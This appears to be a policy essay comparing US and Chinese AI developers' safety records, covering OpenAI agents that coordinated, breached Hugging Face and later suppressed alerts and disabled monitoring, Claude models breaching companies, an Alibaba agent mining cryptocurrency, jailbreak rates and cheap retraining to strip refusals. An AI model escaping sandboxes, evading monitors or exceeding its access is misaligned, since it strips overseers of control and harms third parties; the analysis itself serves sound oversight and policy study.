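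Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A model can therefore behave worse in a group than alone, and a safety test that runs one agent at a time could miss this.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings, but they report that it removed nothing important beyond what they flagged. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so most of what is known about its staff's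 mistakes comes from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI missed

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and restarted its tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests |
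| 10–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's research computers | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its role |

Colleagues had seen signs in May that the agents were communicating, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't realise this. About seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert. Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed it, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

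OpenAI was already using monitors on many training runs to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had also left out protections from the tested model that its customers' versions have. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

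A company has good reason to remove safeguards when testing the worst a model can do, but it also most needs to monitor the model during those tests. OpenAI had a tool that would probably have caught the problem and didn't use it, so the incident is fairly strong evidence of carelessness.

The company has since made monitoring compulsory for tests and reinforcement-learning runs (training that rewards a model for good results) in which its most capable models can use tools. If a monitor raises its most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

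### Lawsuits and inquiries

Several American states took up the case. In August Alabama issued a subpoena to OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued the company on 16 November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

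Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, China's state-run news agency, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This is the most important allegation for comparing developers.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count differently, but complying with an order to change its practices could easily cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

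OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

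Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the European duties that bind both Chinese and American developers may do little about accidents that happen before a model goes on sale.

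### Anthropic found three more

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that three Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations, the first time in April. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed, according to The State of AI.

The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by Claude to escape. It suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and told the three companies what had happened.

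Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet for up to three months nobody there knew that its models had hacked real companies. It found out because a rival's announcement prompted it to look. A developer in either country that hasn't searched its records in the same way can't be confident that it has had no such accident.

### Chinese accidents, and misuse of both countries' models

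Chinese companies have had agent accidents too. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from a team at Alibaba at the end of 2025, describes an agent that opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine during training and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the activity. There was no known outside victim, so the consequences were much smaller than at Hugging Face. In both cases, though, a model in development used its access for something its developer hadn't asked for, and ordinary security tools caught it.

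DeepSeek's best-known failure was leaving a database open to anyone on the internet, with users' chats and secret keys inside. The security company Wiz found it in January 2025, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Weak security mattered less for model theft while DeepSeek was giving its weights away, but it will matter more if the company withholds dangerous weights under its new policy.

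Perhaps the best-documented case of misuse involves an American model and a Chinese group. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and the company favours tougher controls on China. Still, it would gain little by inventing an embarrassing failure of its own safeguards.

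The case also shows why misuse of Chinese models is harder to count. Because the hackers used Anthropic's service, the company could see what they were doing and close their accounts. If they had run a downloaded Qwen model on their own machines, Alibaba would have had no logs to search. The security company Check Point reported in February 2025 that criminals were using DeepSeek and Qwen to help produce malicious content, but outsiders generally learn of such cases only when criminals discuss them or investigators recover their files. Hosted American models could therefore account for most known misuse cases even if criminals used Chinese models just as often.

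### What employees can say

Employees may know about accidents and pressures that their companies don't disclose. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several people responsible for safety and ethics left OpenAI in 2026, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. These departures alone are weak evidence, since people leave jobs for many reasons. Later that year Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and David Robinson from OpenAI, and both publicly criticised how the companies were handling safety.

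In November Axios reported that many employees at the two companies feared their strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to launch. Such fears can help advertise a product by making it sound powerful, but they are awkward for OpenAI while California is suing it for misleading the public about safety.

Chinese employees could probably not speak as freely, although the podcast remarks of the former DeepSeek researcher Tu Jinhao show that speaking out is possible. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said publicly that self-improving AI will require international cooperation (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). But talking about the dangers of AI in general is easier than accusing your own employer, particularly when companies have reason to avoid alarming the authorities.

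Worried staff may also be able to raise serious concerns with the government without going public, because Chinese developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators, according to ChinaTalk. One of its contributors expects most discussions about advanced capabilities to happen in private. The lack of public resignations in protest is therefore very weak evidence of how Chinese engineers feel.

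### Work that companies stopped or delayed

Giving up time or sales is better evidence of care than promising to do so. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring now uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, although the figure varies widely. Experts estimated that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

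OpenAI's pause was partly damage control, because it had just learned that agents could take over its research computers. Continuing as before would have been reckless even by commercial standards.

Two other decisions look more voluntary. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways the usual tests hadn't caught (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision stopped one release and not the whole product line.

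According to Liu, OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. OpenAI may have meant the August pause, so its statement is not firm evidence of a second one.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that no safety or security incident had caused it. If Amodei's account is accurate, this makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead.

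Limiting who can use a model is another form of restraint, but it can fail. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to a small group of business partners. Within days, the company was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to the model through a supplier's systems (Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

In July 2026 there was little sign of similar caution in China. One ChinaTalk contributor wrote that Z.ai and Moonshot seemed to have released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without close scrutiny. By the end of November there were more signs of caution. Thorbecke lists several, including Moonshot's decision to weaken the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

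The three companies gave up different amounts in making these choices. Moonshot gave up an ability that some customers would have paid for. Z.ai gave up some time by using a staged release, which protects the public only if the company is willing to stop between stages. Alibaba may have given up nothing, since Chinese developers have also begun to close their models to make more money.

None of the Chinese examples is a pause in training. A company that is behind may see less need to pause, because others have already built models as strong as the one it plans to train next. It could also pause without telling anyone. On the public evidence, American developers have given up more for safety, though they also had more reason to worry about their own models.

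### Why the American list is longer

Part of the difference comes from ability, since an agent can't break into another company if it isn't good enough at hacking. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in the joint British and American exploit tests. A Chinese developer may therefore have had no such accident because its models are weak, not because its precautions are strong. Which explanation is right will become clearer only as its models improve. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach the level of its own soon.

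The number of accidents also depends on how much a developer tests. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during dangerous-capability evaluations, which safety researchers want companies to run. A developer that never tests its agents' hacking skills can't have an accident in such a test, but it may unknowingly release a dangerous model. Running more agents also creates more chances for one to misbehave, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands for a single set of experiments.

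Finally, American companies face more pressure to disclose incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew about its own role, and California's investigation produced the allegation about 80 incidents. SB 53 requires American companies to report critical safety incidents, while China's reporting rule may not cover a model that misbehaves in a private test. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could close that gap.

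Two developers could have the same number of accidents but very different public records if one's accidents were much less likely to become public. For example, suppose a Chinese developer also lost control of its agents 80 times, and each incident independently had a 1% chance of becoming public. There would be a 45% chance that the public never heard of any of them. At OpenAI's alleged disclosure rate of about a third, that chance would be almost zero.

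## How far behind Chinese developers are and what open release changes

A careless developer can be less dangerous than a careful one if its model is weaker. Chinese developers' thinner precautions therefore matter more as their models approach the best American ones. Most estimates put Chinese models about three to seven months behind, but most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States.

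### Counting the gap in months

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

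This count rises by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the company was only about 52 days behind. On another index, Kimi initially ranked above Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model, scores 160 on an index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place this score between those of GPT-5.4, from March (157), and GPT-5.5, from April (162). In October, GLM-5.3 was therefore six to seven months behind, and the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

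Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's other estimates, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives one based on the length of tasks a model can complete.

| What the tests measure | Date | How far open models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
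| Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| General ability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

Open models lag further on tests that their developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures implied two.

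It's unclear whether the gap is growing. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on cybersecurity through most of 2025, so its latest range is narrower. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But trends this short often don't last, and China's chip shortage could widen the gap again.

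All these estimates also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, so its best internal model may pull further ahead of its public ones while the measured gap between the two countries shrinks. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but American companies have more computing power to build them, so the true gap between the two countries' best models is probably larger than the gap between their public ones. Private models matter a good deal for loss of control, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

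### The gap in computing power

The gap in hardware is much larger than a few months. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total computing power of the AI chips that the two companies will make in 2026. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Its best chip this year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips will have roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

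Huawei's 2026 chip has half the performance of a chip Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, partly because export controls deny it the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips and wiring 8,192 of them into a single system, whereas Nvidia links 72 at full speed. But Nvidia is improving too, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

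The 25-fold figure compares two companies, and the gap between the countries is smaller. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips they bought, rented or smuggled. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is about a sevenfold difference, close to Rhodium Group's estimate of sixfold for 2027 under current policy.

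Chinese developers can be only months behind with a seventh of the computing power, partly because repeating an advance takes less computation than making it first. But test scores don't measure how many copies of a model its developer can run. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). If AI systems start doing most AI research, the number of copies a developer can run will matter much more, and a three-month lag could grow quickly.

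### What a head start is worth

If American developers are ahead, they will usually meet new dangers first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later Z.ai had a downloadable model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

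So Anthropic's caution delayed public access to this ability by months but didn't prevent it. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models were making the question of who should have Mythos irrelevant.

An example with invented numbers shows what a delay can achieve. Suppose criminals ask AI for help with serious attacks 100 times a month, and the careful leader's model helps five times. Later, a careless follower's model reaches the same ability, all the criminals switch to it, and it helps 95 times a month. Each month of delay before that happens means 90 fewer cases in which criminals get help.

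| Follower's lag | Successful requests in the first year | Successful requests in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 600 | 1,740 |
| 9 months | 330 | 1,470 |
| Never arrives | 60 | 120 |

Lengthening the lag from six months to nine prevents 45% of the successful requests in the first year, but only 16% over two years. The follower causes nearly all the harm in the first two rows even though it is never ahead, so being behind does little to justify weak safeguards against this kind of misuse.

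A delay is more useful if defenders repair software before the follower catches up. UK AISI warns that a narrower gap leaves them less time to do so, according to The Decoder. Even after developers fix a flaw, users may remain exposed until they receive the fix. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed repairs to the Firefox browser that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. It identified what each repair was for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

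Criminals and defenders now both use such models, so it is hard to tell who gains more. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses a surge of serious software flaws in October that some people called "Black October". Lambert took the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the flaws.

Loss of control is different, because a developer can have an accident without having any customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face at a time when Chinese models were probably too weak to do the same. If the leader publishes what happened, a follower can learn from the accident and start monitoring its own agents before they become that capable, so the lag can also make the follower safer.

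### Judging models by what they can do

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than how they compare with American ones. Remler reasons that a Chinese model able to run a cyberattack by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better at it, and that watching the gap makes officials complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks. The paper therefore calls for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. By June 2026 the department had published three, each weeks or months late.

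This is right about misuse, where every capable model is a separate source of danger. It is less helpful if the main danger comes from whoever first builds a decisive system, because it then matters a lot who is ahead.

A standard based on ability also applies to everyone. American models will usually cross any fixed line first, and some, such as xAI's Grok 4.5, have had very weak safeguards. Yet Remler complains that Western researchers exaggerate the risks of American AI while giving Chinese developers "a free pass". Remler's main reason for treating Chinese models differently is that the Communist Party can compel companies to serve it. That is a reason to slow China, but it has little to do with how careful its developers are. *Red Lines* also relies on CAISI's 12-fold hijacking figure for DeepSeek. The paper appeared a month before CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which gave a milder picture.

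In a joint report published in November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party write that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. By Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind a few weeks earlier. But a six-month gap is no longer safe, because the American models of the spring were already good enough at hacking to worry their own developers.

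### What anyone can do with downloaded weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't add a filter to the copies people have downloaded, cut off a criminal who has one, or withdraw the model. It can release a better version, but criminals can keep the old one.

Users can also remove any refusals the company trained into the model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a case from the House report in which someone retrained Z.ai's newest model, at an estimated cost of $4,400, until it refused only 3% to 6% of requests, down from about 95%. That is a modest one-off expense for a criminal gang, and anyone who receives the altered copy pays nothing.

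Retraining may not even be necessary, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web. A company that releases open weights therefore has to rely mostly on keeping dangerous information out of the model, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that a Chinese open model can help someone commit a serious crime, but not that the attacker would have failed with an American one.

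Open weights also make the developer easier to check. Researchers can look inside a downloaded model for hidden behaviour, compare their results and test the same model again years later, whereas a hosted model can change overnight. American and Chinese evaluators have learned much of what they know about DeepSeek's models this way. Defenders can run such models on private data without sending it to anyone, and nobody else can switch the model off during an emergency. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's hacking skills can help defenders too.

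Despite these benefits, developers still need to test a model before release. If anything, developers of open models need to be more careful than developers of closed ones, because they can't correct their mistakes afterward.

### Open models are not all Chinese

Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, so people can easily mistake the risks of open weights for risks of Chinese AI. The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public collection over the past year. In the ranking they used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

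Eleven days after the committees' report, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, now the best American open model. By Raschka's measure, it is 177 days behind the closed frontier. Even if no Chinese company had ever published model weights, and nothing else had changed, criminals could still have downloaded Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Some Chinese developers are becoming less open. Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest flagship closed, and under its new rules DeepSeek keeps a model's weights private by default if the model matches the leading closed models in a dangerous area. New licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, although criminals can ignore these terms.

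Companies choose openness largely for business reasons. Krywko explains that publishing weights lets other companies run Moonshot's model on their own computers, which helps a company that is short of chips. Keeping a model closed can be just as commercial, so whether a company publishes its weights doesn't by itself show how careful it is.

To find out whether Chinese developers are less careful, evaluators should compare open models with open models. They could give Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo the same jailbreaks and retraining, and report how much dangerous help each then provides. If Ergo did no better, much of the danger people attribute to Chinese developers would come from open release.

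### How American progress reaches China

One reason the gap stays small is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can't copy everything this way, but it can avoid much of the expense of working out what good answers look like. If it keeps the useful answers and discards the refusals, it may copy the stronger model's ability without its precautions.

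Distillation is a normal technique that companies often use on their own models. The dispute is about using it on a rival's model against the rival's terms. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to disguise where the requests came from, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew.

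The agencies list GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. This is puzzling, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Perhaps the agencies meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

The accusation against Moonshot has been the most publicly debated. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of using Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that doing everything in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

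Xia's reply is good evidence that Moonshot didn't build K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but weaker evidence that it used none of them, because a developer can add such data in the last stage of training. The dates are also uncertain. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was public by about 9 June, which would have given Moonshot 36 days.

China's government rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Outside researchers said the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). The agencies repeated the accusation two months later. Moonshot probably learned something from American models, but nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's ability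 came from them.

If distillation matters as much as the agencies think, American companies help Chinese developers improve each time they release a stronger model. Racing ahead would then extend the American lead less than it seems to, and keeping a model private would slow followers as well as protect the public. The agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

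Stealing a model's weights would be far more serious than distilling the model. A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original and arrives later. A thief would have the original immediately, could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and would need only enough chips to run it. The risk from a careless developer in one country therefore depends partly on how well a careful developer in another country protects its computers.

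### American companies that use Chinese models

The House committees spent seven months investigating three American companies that use Chinese open models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

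The chairmen fear that American business will become dependent on technology that Beijing can influence, as it did with Huawei's network equipment. They also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. That would be a serious fault in a coding tool, whether it came from deliberate sabotage or clumsy political training.

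The companies' answers make the dependence look milder. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash said that replacing one model might take six months but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment on the finished report. In August, Chinese industry experts had dismissed the inquiry as political and warned that it would raise costs for Americans, according to *US lawmakers' request for information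 from DoorDash* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, and building better American open models. A ban could protect the agencies and companies that obey it from hidden faults in those models, but it wouldn't stop criminals from downloading them. A stronger American open model would give criminals another option.

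## What slowing one side does to safety on both

The comparisons so far describe developers under the chip controls already in force. Tighter controls would change how those developers behave. A Chinese developer with fewer chips might test less, and an American developer with a longer lead might test more or just build faster. In the simple models of risk described earlier, modest changes of this kind could cancel the benefit of slowing a more dangerous rival.

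### The complaint from Shanghai

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, technology fellows at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what people told them there. Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as obeying government rules, which they already find burdensome, and not as a research priority. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The laboratories' plans hardly addressed the risk of losing control of AI.

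Several people also told Graylin that American chip restrictions make matters worse. They argued that a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners, so the United States would let China have more chips if it really cared about safety. Adapting models to Chinese-made chips also takes engineers' time, some of which could presumably go to safety work.

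Graylin doesn't name these people, and many of those he met wanted the restrictions lifted. Their most frequent request was that Washington take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this. The argument could still be right even if the people making it want the restrictions lifted.

Triolo left the same conference more hopeful. He thinks the Chinese debate has progressed a lot since 2025, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now treats safety as an engineering problem that needs testing throughout a model's development. But he saw little public evidence that the laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. We can therefore infer little from its progress about what those companies do with their own chips.

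### What testing costs and where extra chips would go

Testing a finished model seems to cost little for a frontier developer. FAR.AI used the equivalent of a little over $14,000 searching for a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 and didn't find one. Even the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, an unusually large job, probably cost no more than $15 million. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Since $15 million is less than a thousandth of the yearly average, a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for Alibaba Cloud's F in risk assessment.

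Monitoring takes much more computing power than testing a model before release. OpenAI's monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. A company that is already turning customers away, as Moonshot did in July, would have to give up paying work to run anything similar. The complaint from Shanghai is therefore a weak excuse for not testing a model before release but a better one for not monitoring agents around the clock, and monitoring probably matters more for preventing loss of control.

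If Chinese companies had more chips, they would probably use most of them to build stronger models. Tu Jinhao, the former DeepSeek researcher, said that most computing power already went to training because of the drive to catch up. American companies have had the chips, so their record is a rough test of whether more chips make a company safer. xAI has far more computing power than Z.ai, yet it got a lower grade in the AI Safety Index, and FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5 for $58. Several Chinese companies also became more careful in 2026, while the controls were in force, by taking steps that didn't need many chips. DeepSeek published its policy, Tencent brought in outside testers before a release, and Moonshot removed hacking data from a model.

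In the example from the second simple model, the Chinese side's systems carried an 8% risk of catastrophe without precautions, and its precautions removed a quarter of that, leaving 6%. If more chips let it build stronger systems that carried a 20% risk without precautions, its precautions would have to remove 70% of the risk, rather than a quarter, to keep it at 6%.

The result changes if chips add little to capability. If easing the controls raised the underlying risk only from 8% to 9%, and let Chinese developers take precautions that removed 40% of it, the remaining risk would fall from 6% to 5.4%. Chips might matter that little, since Chinese developers are only months behind with about a seventh of America's computing power. But the risk would fall only if they used a good part of the extra chips for precautions, and I know of no rule in either country that would make them. The risk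 figures are invented, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Controls may also affect safety in ways unrelated to testing budgets. A shortage of chips is one reason to publish a model's weights, and the guardrails don't come with the downloaded model. Controls can also give a company something to hide. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. If the reports are true, DeepSeek would be taking a risk by letting outside evaluators examine how it trained the model.

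### How a lead is supposed to buy time

On the American side, the main safety argument for controls is that a company with a rival close behind feels it can't be careful without being overtaken. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would be most productive if the United States were far ahead.

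Dario Amodei had given a shorter version of this argument in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. Asked how he came to support export controls after years of warning about racing, he replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race in which the two countries were equally matched.

A longer American lead could reduce risk even if Chinese developers were just as careful as American ones, provided that American developers used the extra time to improve safety. In Gan's simulation of a policy similar to chip controls, about three-quarters of the benefit depended on the leader doing so. Anthropic's argument for a longer lead also uses the premise that Chinese developers are less safe, and its paper cites CAISI's jailbreak results for DeepSeek.

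The lead may also not last. Rhodium Group estimates that, with strict enforcement, the American advantage in computing power in 2030 would be 17-fold if China's chipmakers struggle but only fivefold if they do well, slightly less than the advantage expected for 2027 under current policy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards making its own chips. If he is right, tighter controls make the fivefold outcome more likely.

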